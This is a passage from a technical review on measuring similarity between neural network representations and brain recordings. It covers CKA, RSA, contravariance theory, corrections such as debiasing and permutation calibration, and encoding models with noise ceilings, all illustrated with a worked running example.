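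With stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and preferred directions at the same angles, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the inner product between the responses to any two stimuli is 0. If all the preferred directions shift by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71. It shares one of them with each neighbouring stimulus, so the inner product between neighbours' responses is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. For a shift of φ between 0° and 90°, this inner product is sin φ cos φ.

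The shift doesn't affect what a linear readout can recover. Subtracting the activity of neurons with opposite preferred directions gives the cosine and sine of the stimulus direction relative to those preferred directions, and rotating the readout weights by φ corrects for the shift.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a shift preserves the geometry only if it rotates or reflects the activity patterns. The 45° shift does neither, because it makes perpendicular patterns no longer perpendicular. They also find that ordinary training noise or a penalty on activity can make such codes drift, so the inner products change over time while the function stays the same.

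A preference for small weights does not single out one shift of the code. When the code is treated as a network that returns both coordinates of any point in the plane, its squared weights add up to 8 at every shift, which is the minimum for any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes this function. The minimum-norm theorem does not cover this case because the code consists of two pairs of opposite units, like ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

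The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If an animal needs to distinguish horizontal and vertical from other directions, the shift may affect how well it can do so.

### Homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues present homomorphic encryption, a method of computing with encrypted data, as the extreme case. A simple readout can't recover the features there, although it can in all the cases above.

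A scheme from 2010 encrypts a bit m as the number m + 2r + pq, where p is a secret odd number and r and q are random, with r much smaller than p. The remainder after dividing by p is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0. With p = 101, the numbers 5,764 and 1,223 both decrypt to 1, since they leave remainders of 7 and 11. Their sum, 6,987, leaves a remainder of 18, so it decrypts to 0, which is the XOR of the two bits.

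The distances between encrypted numbers depend almost entirely on the random q, so two encryptions of the same bit can be much further apart than encryptions of different bits. Someone comparing the activity of such a system with that of an ordinary one would find no meaningful similarity at any step, although both carry out the same computation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the method's slowness hints at the practical pressures that push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations.

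### Contravariance theory

The main reply to these results is that hard tasks restrict the possible solutions much more than simple ones do. Under the contravariance principle, the harder the task, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it. Two of the principle's proponents set it out informally in 2024, and *Contravariance Theory* turns it into theorems about two networks, A and B, that perform the same task.

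The theorems distinguish weak from strong alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns A's activity into B's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A matches a single unit in B, up to a scale factor. One might expect weak alignment to be much easier to achieve, since a linear map can mix units freely. But if two successive layers are weakly aligned, the share of A's units in the first of them that have an exact match in B is at least

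$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where d is the number of units in A's layer, and m is the smallest number of units that any network of the same design must use in that layer to perform the task as well as A does. If the task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of A's units have a match.

The proof relies on the bends in ReLU units. Each unit bends where its input crosses zero, and a linear map that loses no information can't remove or create a bend. If B mixed A's units before the nonlinearity, B's bends would fall in different places from A's, and the next layers of the two networks could not be weakly aligned. So the bends must coincide, which means the units match.

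A unit counts towards m only if inputs fall on both sides of its bend, the next layer uses its output, and no other counted unit bends in the same place. An easy task may need few such units, in which case the bound is close to zero and allows nearly all the freedom described above.

A second theorem explains why layers might be weakly aligned. If two networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant, weak alignment at the last layer implies strong alignment at each earlier one, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. *Contravariance Theory* calls this zippering, after a pattern in image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinearity, much less so just after it, and close again after the next layer of weights.

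Both theorems also have approximate versions, because real networks are never exactly aligned. In these versions, most of the required units are still nearly matched when the errors are small. The approximate versions contain constants that nobody has yet calculated for standard networks. The second theorem also assumes that training doesn't lead networks to the exceptional weights, and nobody has tested this assumption.

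These results don't cover raw RSA and CKA scores, because matching units can differ in scale and in number of copies. In the running example, every unit in the network with nine copies of h has an exact match in the original, and vice versa, but the two networks' CKA is only 0.78. It falls towards 0.11 as the number of copies grows. Minimality rules out the copies, but one can still enlarge a ReLU unit's activity and shrink its readout weights to compensate. *Contravariance Theory* proves that weak alignment gives no guarantee for raw RSA, but does give one for scores that first correct for copies and scale.

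The theory can explain why two networks contain the same units without implying that a unit's variance reflects its importance. It also predicts that, among networks that perform hard tasks well, regression scores should track behaviour more closely than raw RSA or CKA scores do. One comparison found the opposite. *Contravariance Theory* attributes this result to the many untrained and poorly performing networks in the sample. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has repeated the comparison without those networks.

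In transformers, the theorems predict matching attention heads and matching units inside each layer's multilayer perceptron. For the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, they predict only weak alignment. Many studies of language models measure features in the residual stream, where the direction of a single coordinate may have no special meaning even if the theory is right.

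The most serious disagreement is about redundancy. Theiss and colleagues object that developers usually build larger networks for harder tasks, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink as the task gets harder. *Contravariance Theory* replies that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights. It adds that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use much of the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because a model can improve with size and still have many redundant units. Measuring m would require narrowing or pruning individual layers and retraining the network to find how few units it needs.

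## Controls for comparing representations

Researchers have proposed many corrections for misleading similarity scores. Some change the inputs, some adjust the tables of distances or inner products, and some estimate the score that chance would produce. Each correction addresses a particular confound, but most don't remove the advantage of strong features. In the running example, the two-feature network has a CKA of 0.994 with a network that computes only e and 0.110 with one that computes only h. A simple way to test any correction is to see how it changes these two scores.

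### Balanced inputs

To balance features, a researcher labels a pool of inputs with the value of every known feature and selects equal numbers from each combination of values. This removes correlations between features, which can make networks that compute different things look alike. When e and h agree on 90% of inputs, an e-only network and an h-only network have a CKA of 0.64. In a pool of 1,000 such inputs, the two rarer combinations occur 50 times each. A balanced selection therefore keeps 50 inputs per combination, and the CKA falls to 0.

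This control discards the other 800 inputs. The number discarded rises quickly with the number of features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, some of which may never occur in real images or sentences.

Balancing the inputs does not help CKA detect a weak feature, because the scores of 0.994 and 0.110 are already for balanced inputs. Holding the strong feature constant helps more. If every input has e = +1, the two-feature layer varies only along v, and its CKA with the h-only network is 1. Holding h constant gives a CKA of 1 with the e-only network. Together, the comparisons show that the two-feature network shares a feature with each of the others, but they require separate sets of inputs, and the researcher must already know about e and h.

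### Regressing out similarity between the inputs

Two pictures with similar pixels usually produce similar activity in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this source of agreement by regression. They build a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table K:

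$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They then compute RSA or CKA from the two adjusted tables. (CKA needs one more step, because the subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which they set to zero.)

Their first example shows how serious the confound can be. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained image classifier, and compared the first layers on 20 small photographs. The CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

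In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether 50 pairs of trained networks scored higher than random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did with corrected CKA, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how they randomised the weights. From the seventh block on, no pairs did with either version. This may be because the networks, which were trained on different image sets, really differ there. It may also be because the correction assumes that the input similarities simply add to the rest of the table, which is less plausible after many layers of processing. Regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the input similarities helped in deep blocks, but it also discards everything the two networks had computed in common up to that point.

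The correction does little for h in the running example. Suppose the raw input is five independent values of ±1, one that determines e and four whose parity is h. The best α̂ for the two-feature network is 1.8, which lowers the weight of e in its table from 9 to 7.2 and leaves h at 1. The corrected CKA is 0.990 with the e-only network and 0.138 with the h-only network. If the inputs differed only in e and a few faint details, the correction would remove e almost completely, even though the network outputs e. How much of a feature survives the correction therefore depends on how visible it is in the raw input, not on its role in the network.

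There is also little evidence that the corrected scores track differences in behaviour better. Across 50 image classifiers, the average rank correlation between the networks' dissimilarity and their difference in accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145 with the correction.

### Partial RSA

The same regression works for any feature whose value a researcher knows. In partial RSA, one builds a model table for each feature, listing how far apart every two inputs would be if that feature were all that mattered. For e, the squared distance is 0 if two inputs have the same value and 4 if they don't. One then fits the network's distances D as a weighted sum of the model tables:

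$$D = \beta_e D_e + \beta_h D_h + \text{residual}$$

In the running example, the weights β_e = 9 and β_h = 1 fit the distances of 4, 36 and 40 exactly. The ordinary correlation between D and D_h was −0.41, but the partial correlation, which removes what D_e explains, is 1. The weights recover the strength of each feature, and the partial correlation shows that h is present.

Two networks can be compared by subtracting the known features from both tables and correlating what is left. This corrects the misleadingly high similarity between two networks that share a strong feature e, which neither network uses, and that each output a different weak feature. Subtracting e lowers their CKA from 0.988 to 0.

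The method depends on correct model tables, which are easy to build for a yes-or-no feature but not for colour, where someone has to decide whether red is closer to orange than to purple. If two features are correlated, the regression cannot attribute the variance they share to either one. Ordinary significance tests are also doubtful because each input appears in many pairs, so the entries of a table are not independent. Cui and colleagues tested for this problem in their regressions and did not find it, but shuffling whole inputs is a safer test than treating every pair as a separate observation.

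### Untrained networks as a baseline

Untrained networks can serve as a baseline for similarity scores, as they do for probes. Correcting for this baseline removes similarity that comes from the architecture and the inputs, without requiring a list of features. If s is the trained networks' score, s₀ is the untrained networks' score, and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀).

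*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) applies a scale of this kind to speech. It uses RSA to compare 27 representations with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Pretrained speech and audio models had a typical score of 0.900, and simple spectral features, which involve no learning, had 0.854. Untrained networks scored 0.502, so both results are less impressive than they look. On the corrected scale, the pretrained models are about 80% of the way from an untrained network to a perfect match, and the spectral features are 71% of the way.

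The untrained baseline is harder to interpret when two networks are compared. Untrained networks mostly preserve the geometry of their inputs, so they are very similar to one another, and training can make them less similar. Cui and colleagues found a higher CKA between random networks than between trained ones, and image classifiers trained on texture were less alike than untrained ones. Two trained networks can therefore score below the baseline even if training gave them something in common. The control also penalizes easy features, as it does in probing.

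### Few inputs and many units

CKA can be close to its maximum for pure noise. If two systems have P₁ and P₂ units with independent random activity, and the researcher presents N inputs, the expected score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

This follows from a formula quoted by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. It gives these values for two unrelated systems of equal size:

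| Inputs | Units in each system | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

The cause is the diagonal of each table, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These values are always positive and grow with the number of units, so both tables have a large diagonal regardless of what the systems compute. With few inputs, the diagonal makes up much of the table.

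Debiased CKA corrects for these self-comparisons. Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, and the debiased score stayed at zero while the ordinary score rose. When they shuffled the images in real brain recordings, so that the network and the brain no longer responded to the same image in each row, ordinary CKA hardly changed. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that in language models, adding noise or shuffling even raised ordinary CKA, but not debiased CKA.

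Some bias remains after the standard correction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) notes that researchers usually sample the neurons as well as the inputs, and offers an estimator that corrects for both. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that this estimator is still somewhat biased, and that reducing the bias often makes the estimate noisier. CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another generally gives a biased result. The paper instead proposes a squared distance that adds and subtracts the same kinds of terms rather than dividing them, which makes an unbiased estimate possible.

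### Permutation calibration

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for every measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a procedure that works for all of them:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the two systems.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one system, so that its rows no longer match the other's, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times (they used 200).
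3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one among them.
4. Report the calibrated score

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that shuffled data could easily produce scores 0.

With the running example's four inputs, calibration reduces every score to 0. Shuffling the e-only network's inputs reproduces the original division into two pairs a third of the time, so the threshold is 0.994 and the calibrated score is 0. With thousands of inputs, the threshold falls almost to zero and the calibrated scores return to about 0.994 and 0.110. Calibration therefore corrects for a small sample but not for the bias toward strong features.

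The procedure also corrects a bias that debiased CKA does not. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This gives 100 chances of a high score for two 10-layer models and 10,000 for two 100-layer models. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the best match each time, and calibrate the reported best match against those maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum was not enough to correct the bias.

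The researchers used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This 2024 proposal holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Larger models have more units and more layers, both of which bias similarity scores upward. The researchers repeated the original analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images.

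| Measure | Correlation with language ability, uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. For unrelated models, its expected value is k/(n − 1), with k neighbours and n inputs, which doesn't depend on the number of units. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in their overall geometry. Much of the reported convergence in CKA was an effect of model size. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and a method that sets everything below a threshold to 0 will also hide weak but real similarity.

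Shared neighbours depend less on variance than CKA does. In the running example, an input's closest neighbours have the same e and the same h, as long as the gap along v is larger than the noise. But agreement about neighbours does not measure quality either. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained networks on independently noisy data and measured how well the neighbours in one network predicted those in another. As the amount of training data grew, agreement fell to a minimum near the point where the networks could only just fit their data, then rose again. Networks that agreed more did not always perform better on new data.

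Shuffling tests the weak hypothesis that the two systems are unrelated. Two random networks that both preserve the pixels of their inputs would pass easily. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so a researcher has to shuffle such inputs in a way that keeps the groups intact.

### Removing components and whitening

Under the controls so far, strong features still dominate the score unless a researcher specifies them. Two other controls act on variance directly. The first is to delete the leading principal components before computing the score. This makes sense when a researcher has reason to think these components are artefacts, such as the very large activations of some language models. In the running example, deleting the first component removes e and leaves only h. The network then has a CKA of 0 with the e-only network and 1 with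 the h-only network, which is as misleading as the original result.

Whitening keeps all the components but rescales them to equal variance. If C is the covariance matrix of the layer, the whitened activity is

$$\tilde{x} = C^{-1/2}x$$

For the two-feature layer, this gives e·u + h·v. Its CKA with either single-feature network is 1/√2 (about 0.71), the correct value for two features with equal roles.

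The result is much worse for a more realistic layer. Suppose the layer has 64 units, and the 62 directions other than u and v contain only noise, with a variance of 0.01 each. Before whitening, the noise has no visible effect on the scores. Whitening gives each noise direction the same variance as e and h, so the CKA with either single-feature network is 1/√64, or 0.125. Two such networks that both compute e and h but have independent noise would score only 2/64, or about 0.03.

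A compromise is to divide each component by √(variance + c) instead of its standard deviation. Components with a variance well above c end up nearly equal, and those well below it stay small. With c = 0.1, the results for the 64-unit layer are close to the ideal:

| Treatment of the 64-unit layer | CKA with the e-only network | CKA with the h-only network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| First component removed | 0 | 0.997 |
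| Fully whitened | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Partly whitened, c = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

This works because we know that everything of interest has a variance of at least 1 and everything else has a variance of 0.01. In a real layer, we have to choose c by guessing how little variance a feature can have and still matter. Ignoring the variances replaces a bias towards strong features with a bias towards whatever is most numerous, which is usually noise.

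Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, whitens the representations it compares. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used a version of CCA to compare two copies of the language model BERT trained from different random starting weights, and found the expected weakness. The seventh layers of the two copies were further apart than the seventh layer of one copy was from any other layer of the same copy. They suggest that CCA gives too much weight to small components, which differ between training runs.

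### Canonicalised RSA

If copies, rescaled units and unused units distort the geometry, researchers can remove them before comparing representations. *Contravariance Theory* describes two ways to do this for a layer of ReLU units, both starting from the weights. Both merge units that carry the same signal and drop units whose contributions cancel or that the next layer doesn't use. This leaves only what Theiss and colleagues call the essential part of the geometry.

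The simpler version then gives each remaining unit an equal vote. If f_j lists the responses of unit j to all the inputs and m units remain, the new table of inner products is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{f_j f_j^\top}{\lVert f_j\rVert^2}$$

The other version weights each unit by the balance between the sizes of its activity and its readout weights. In one form, the weight given to a unit is the product of the two sizes. This keeps some information about how much each unit contributes, but the result depends on how one defines the penalty on a unit and on the coordinates of the neighbouring layers.

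Both versions give the right answer for the running example. Suppose one ReLU unit carries 3(e + 1) and another carries h + 1, which become 3e and h after centring. Equal votes make e and h equally strong, and so does the product, because the unit for e has three times the activity and a third of the readout weight. The networks with nine copies of the h unit, a rescaled h unit and an unused unit now each score 1 against the original, instead of 0.78, 0.22 and 0.09 respectively. *Contravariance Theory* proves that, under its assumptions, two networks whose successive layers match up to a linear map always get a perfect score from the equal-vote version. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the score when the layers match only approximately.

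The procedure needs every weight into and out of the layer, so it cannot be applied to brains. It also counts units rather than features of the input. If a network needs one unit for an easy feature and twenty for a hard one, counting units equally favours the hard feature. Finally, the procedure does not remove by-products. Both units in each of the two XOR layers are essential, so it would keep them all and the layers would still have a CKA of 0.20.

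### Similarity scores and functional change

A good correction should produce scores that change when, and only when, a network's function changes. Ding and colleagues test this by collecting a set of representations and taking the one that performs best as a reference. For each of the others, they measure its distance from the reference and the difference in performance. A good distance measure ranks the representations in the same order as the performance differences do.

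In one set of tests, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's representations, smallest first, and measured how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their baseline was the distance between two BERTs with different starting weights. In the last layer, the change measured by CKA exceeded this baseline only after 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. The change measured by CCA exceeded it after about 55% were gone, when accuracy was 75%.

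They also tested orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activity patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared errors that remain. It crossed the line at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. These are the rank correlations for four of the language tests, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
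| Layer and starting weights | Probe accuracy on reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Probe accuracy on reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it is never far behind the best measure. The running example suggests why it does better than CKA on deleted components. When two layers have the same directions, Procrustes compares standard deviations, so e outweighs h by 3 to 1, while CKA compares variances, where the ratio is 9 to 1. Even with Procrustes, however, the e-only network, which cannot report h, is still the closest to the two-feature network. After scaling each layer to the same total variance, its squared Procrustes distance from the two-feature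 network is 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the network that computes both features with equal variance and 1.37 for the h-only network.

The first two rows of the table also rely on probes, which don't show what the network uses. The last two rows are based on the networks' own behaviour, and their correlations are much lower for every measure.

### The choice of inputs and categories

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that this work on measures focuses on the wrong problem, because what researchers compare affects the result more than how they compare it. They test this on vowels because the right answer is known. Two resonances of the vocal tract, measurable from a recording, place every vowel on a plane, and the distances on that plane do not depend on any of the models.

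They wanted to measure the gap between pretrained models and spectral features in how well they match this plane. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, the gap was 0.0545. If two analysts each picked five of those categories, their gaps would differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the effect itself. The number of categories made no measurable difference. Restricting the choice to sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the variation by only about a fifth.

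Other routine decisions also changed the results. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so coarse categories make weak models look better relative to strong ones. In Polish, discarding short vowels shrank the gap from −0.047 to −0.002.

Switching between RSA, CKA and Procrustes had less effect. On a scale from untrained networks to a perfect match, the gap across fifteen languages was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes. RSA and CKA ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, though this fell to 0.87 without the untrained networks and other controls.

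This is strong evidence that researchers should report their categories and try several sets, but weaker evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all favour strong features, so their agreement cannot reveal that bias. The vowel plane is also an unusually easy test, because it has only two dimensions and Khaous and Wisniewski standardise it, so there is probably no weak dimension for the measures to miss. Their results were mixed when they compared rankings instead of gaps. With 14 English categories, rankings of the trained and spectral representations agreed more between two random selections (0.84) than between RSA and Procrustes on the full set (0.64). The choice of categories affected the rankings more than the choice of measure only when there were five categories (0.31).

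The study of convergence, by contrast, used the same inputs throughout, and its conclusion depended on whether the measure was CKA or shared neighbours. *Contravariance Theory* also holds that the choice of measure matters less for hard tasks, but its guarantees exclude raw RSA. In the running example, both the inputs and the measure can change the result. Testing only inputs with e = +1 raises the CKA with the h-only network from 0.110 to 1, while on balanced inputs, whether h is visible depends only on the measure.

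### Features missing from the list

Balancing and partial RSA can separate a strong feature from a weak one, but only if a researcher has listed both. Debiasing, calibration and whitening don't require a list of features, but they don't identify which feature produced a score. Canonicalised RSA requires complete knowledge of the weights instead of a list.

If the list of features to regress out is incomplete, the score can be almost as misleading as before. Suppose two networks share e with a variance of 9 and another feature g with a variance of 4, but each outputs only a third feature of its own, which has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. Their CKA is 97/98, or 0.99. A researcher who knows about e and regresses it out gets 16/17, or 0.94, and may well conclude that the networks have the same function. Regressing out g as well would bring the score to 0, but the researcher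 can't tell from the 0.94 what g is or whether either network uses it.

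## Comparing networks with brains

Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by fitting an encoding model, which is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the network's activity. Unlike RSA or CKA, the regression can give a weak direction in the network a large weight, which should make the comparison less dependent on feature strength. In practice, strength still matters on both sides, because strong features of the network are easier to fit and strong features of the brain make up most of the activity to be predicted.

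### How an encoding model works

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans. Their procedure is typical:

1. Show the same images to the network and the subject. For each image, record the activity z of one network layer and the activity y of one brain region. The region supplies one number per neuron, sensor or voxel (a small block of tissue in a functional MRI scan).
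2. Divide the images into a training set and a test set.
3. On the training set, find the weights W and constants b that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{images}} \lVert y - Wz - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

4. Predict the responses to the test images and correlate them with the measured responses, one neuron or voxel at a time. Average the correlations over the region.
5. Divide the result by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that any model could reach given the noise in the recordings.

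The second term in step 3 penalizes large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. Researchers choose α by trying several values on parts of the training set. Gokce and colleagues also chose the layer for each brain region using only the training set, because picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result.

Suppose the network layer is the one in the running example, 3e·u + 1h·v, and a voxel responds equally to both features, so that y = e + h. If we average the error over the images, ridge regression predicts

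$$\hat y = \frac{9}{9+\alpha}\,e + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,h$$

| Penalty α | Part of e recovered | Part of h recovered | Correlation with the voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0.96 |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |

As in probing, the penalty affects the weak feature more, but the correlation hardly reflects this. At α = 9, the prediction keeps only a tenth of h, yet the correlation is still 0.83.

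More data should help, because the error in step 3 grows with the number of images while the penalty does not. Gokce and colleagues found that the amount of data used to fit the regression affected scores more than anything else they varied, and that scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. Better recovery of weak features may explain part of this gain, but they did not measure the gain for each feature separately.

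### Strong features in the recording

No amount of data removes the bias from the brain's side of the comparison. If the voxel's response is 3e + h, a network that computes only e predicts it with a correlation of 0.95, and a network that computes only h predicts it with a correlation of 0.32. Lampinen and colleagues point out that unpenalized regression doesn't depend on the strength of the signals it predicts from, but depends heavily on the variance of the signals it predicts.

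Scoring every voxel separately weights all voxels equally, which helps if some voxels carry only h. But a strong feature may also occupy more voxels. If 90 voxels carry only e and 10 carry only h, the e-only network still gets an average score of 0.90.

The regression also gives weights near zero to network features that are absent from the brain recording, and a network can contain hundreds of these. A high score therefore means that the strong features of the recording are linearly readable from the network, but it is little evidence that the network's own strong features matter to the brain.

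### Why very different networks score alike

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human visual cortex, using 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses. When other factors were the same, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well, and there was similarly little difference between networks trained only on images and networks trained to match images with text. The images a network was trained on made the largest and most consistent difference.

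This is surprising if brain scores measure how similarly two systems compute. Lampinen and colleagues propose a possible explanation: the simplest or most common features, which a network will learn whatever its objective, may dominate all of these representations. They did not test this hypothesis on the 224 models.

In the running example, a brain region with activity 3e + h₁ could be compared with three networks that all compute e. The first also computes h₁, while the others compute unrelated hard features, h₂ and h₃. Without noise, the scores are 1, 0.95 and 0.95. If noise makes up half of the recording's variance, they fall to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.67 before correction for the noise ceiling. Differences between participants could easily hide a gap of 0.04, even though only the first network has the brain's hard feature.

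Conwell and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the standard methods for linking models to brains "may be too flexible", since the models scored similarly despite having clearly different representations. If so, the regression finds something useful in almost any large network. Their earlier study, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), gives this some support, since reweighting the networks' features raised scores substantially. But the fitted weights predicted responses to thousands of new images equally well, so the improvement was not overfitting.

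*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides the best evidence for shared features. Chen and Bonner looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that these were also the dimensions most similar to human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

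However, a similarity score may barely drop when the other dimensions are removed. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found thousands of components in human visual cortex, with variances that follow a power law. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components and the variance of the k-th is proportional to 1/k. The first ten hold only 39% of the variance, but linear CKA between the full layer and those ten components is 0.97, because CKA squares the variances. Chen and Bonner selected dimensions for being universal, not for having high variance, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to their result. A universal dimension also need not be simple, since networks could all learn the same complicated feature.

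The results of Gokce and colleagues are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with another explanation. Architectures differed clearly when the networks had little training, with CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual system, scoring well and vision transformers lagging behind. With more images and computation, the gaps narrowed and scores levelled off. This could happen because all the networks eventually learned the same dominant features, or because they converged on much more than that, as contravariance theory would predict for a hard task.

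A more direct test would be to remove the shared dimensions from the recordings and score the networks on what remains. If the hypothesis is right, networks that previously tied should then get different scores, provided the remaining signal is strong enough to measure.

### What a noise ceiling leaves out

Even a perfect model cannot predict random fluctuations in a recording. The simplest noise ceiling comes from showing each input to the same person several times. If the repeatable part of the response has variance S, each presentation adds noise with variance N, and the researcher averages n presentations, the largest share of variance a model can explain is

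$$\frac{S}{S+N/n}$$

With a signal variance of S = 10, a noise variance of N = 30 per presentation, and responses averaged over three presentations, the ceiling is 50%. A network that predicts only e, which has a variance of 9, explains 45% of the variance in the averaged responses. Dividing by the ceiling gives 90%, and the remaining 10% is due to the feature the network is missing.

Researchers also often estimate the ceiling from how well one person's brain predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues object that two brains may compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways. If they do, a ceiling based on agreement between people counts part of the computation as noise.

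The two ways of preparing XOR described earlier make this concrete. Suppose brain A has one neuron for "X or Y" and one for "not both", and brain B has one for "X without Y" and one for "Y without X". Neither has any noise. Using linear regression to predict brain B gives these results:

| Predictor | Share of brain B's variance explained | Provides XOR to a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Brain A | 33% | yes |
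| Network that copies X | 33% | no |
| Network that copies X and Y | 67% | no |

Brain A's activity predicts only the XOR signal in B, which is a third of B's variance. The rest of the variance reflects the difference between the inputs 01 and 10, which A does not encode. If the agreement between the brains is used as the ceiling for a network's score, a network that only copies X reaches the ceiling, and one that copies both inputs scores twice as high. XOR cannot be read out linearly from either network. Real brain regions have far more neurons and might contain both encodings, which would reduce the problem.

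Studies of language comprehension find that much of the repeatable response differs between people. In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals* (2025), Tuckute, Lee and colleagues scanned eight people while they listened to 200 sentences, three times each. They extracted principal components from seven participants' responses and used them to predict the eighth's. They fitted separate regression weights for each of the eighth person's voxels, so the components did not have to be in the same place in every brain.

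Predictions were best with two components, which explained 11.91% of the variance in a new person's responses. The ceiling estimated from each person's repeated responses was 41.16%, so the two components explained about 29% of the predictable variance. A second calculation, based on the components' variances, gave 34%, and Tuckute and colleagues summarise the two results as about 32%. If the agreement between people had been used as the ceiling, a model that explained 11.91% would have looked perfect, even though it left more than two thirds of the repeatable variance unexplained.

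The first component tracked how difficult a sentence was to process, and the second tracked how abstract its meaning was. These are broad properties of a whole sentence, and neither would be enough to tell someone what the sentence said, though the participants presumably understood it.

The source of the remaining variance is less clear. In a shorter version of the study, Tuckute and colleagues attribute the components beyond the second to differences between individuals. Such differences can be stable. *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals* reports that a person's responses to concrete concepts were consistent across stories and distinctive enough to identify that person. But stable differences could come from personal associations as well as from different ways of computing the same thing. Some shared components may also have been too weak to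 estimate from seven people and 200 sentences. The objection to between-person ceilings is therefore sound, but these data don't show how much of the unexplained response comes from people computing the same thing in different ways.

Estimating a ceiling from repeated presentations also has a weakness, because every change in the response between repetitions is treated as noise. The review *Under the Mind's Hood* cites several studies in which such changes predicted how well people performed on a task. The changes may reflect shifts in attention or some other part of mental state, and averaging over repetitions removes them.

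### Movement and other strong signals in the brain

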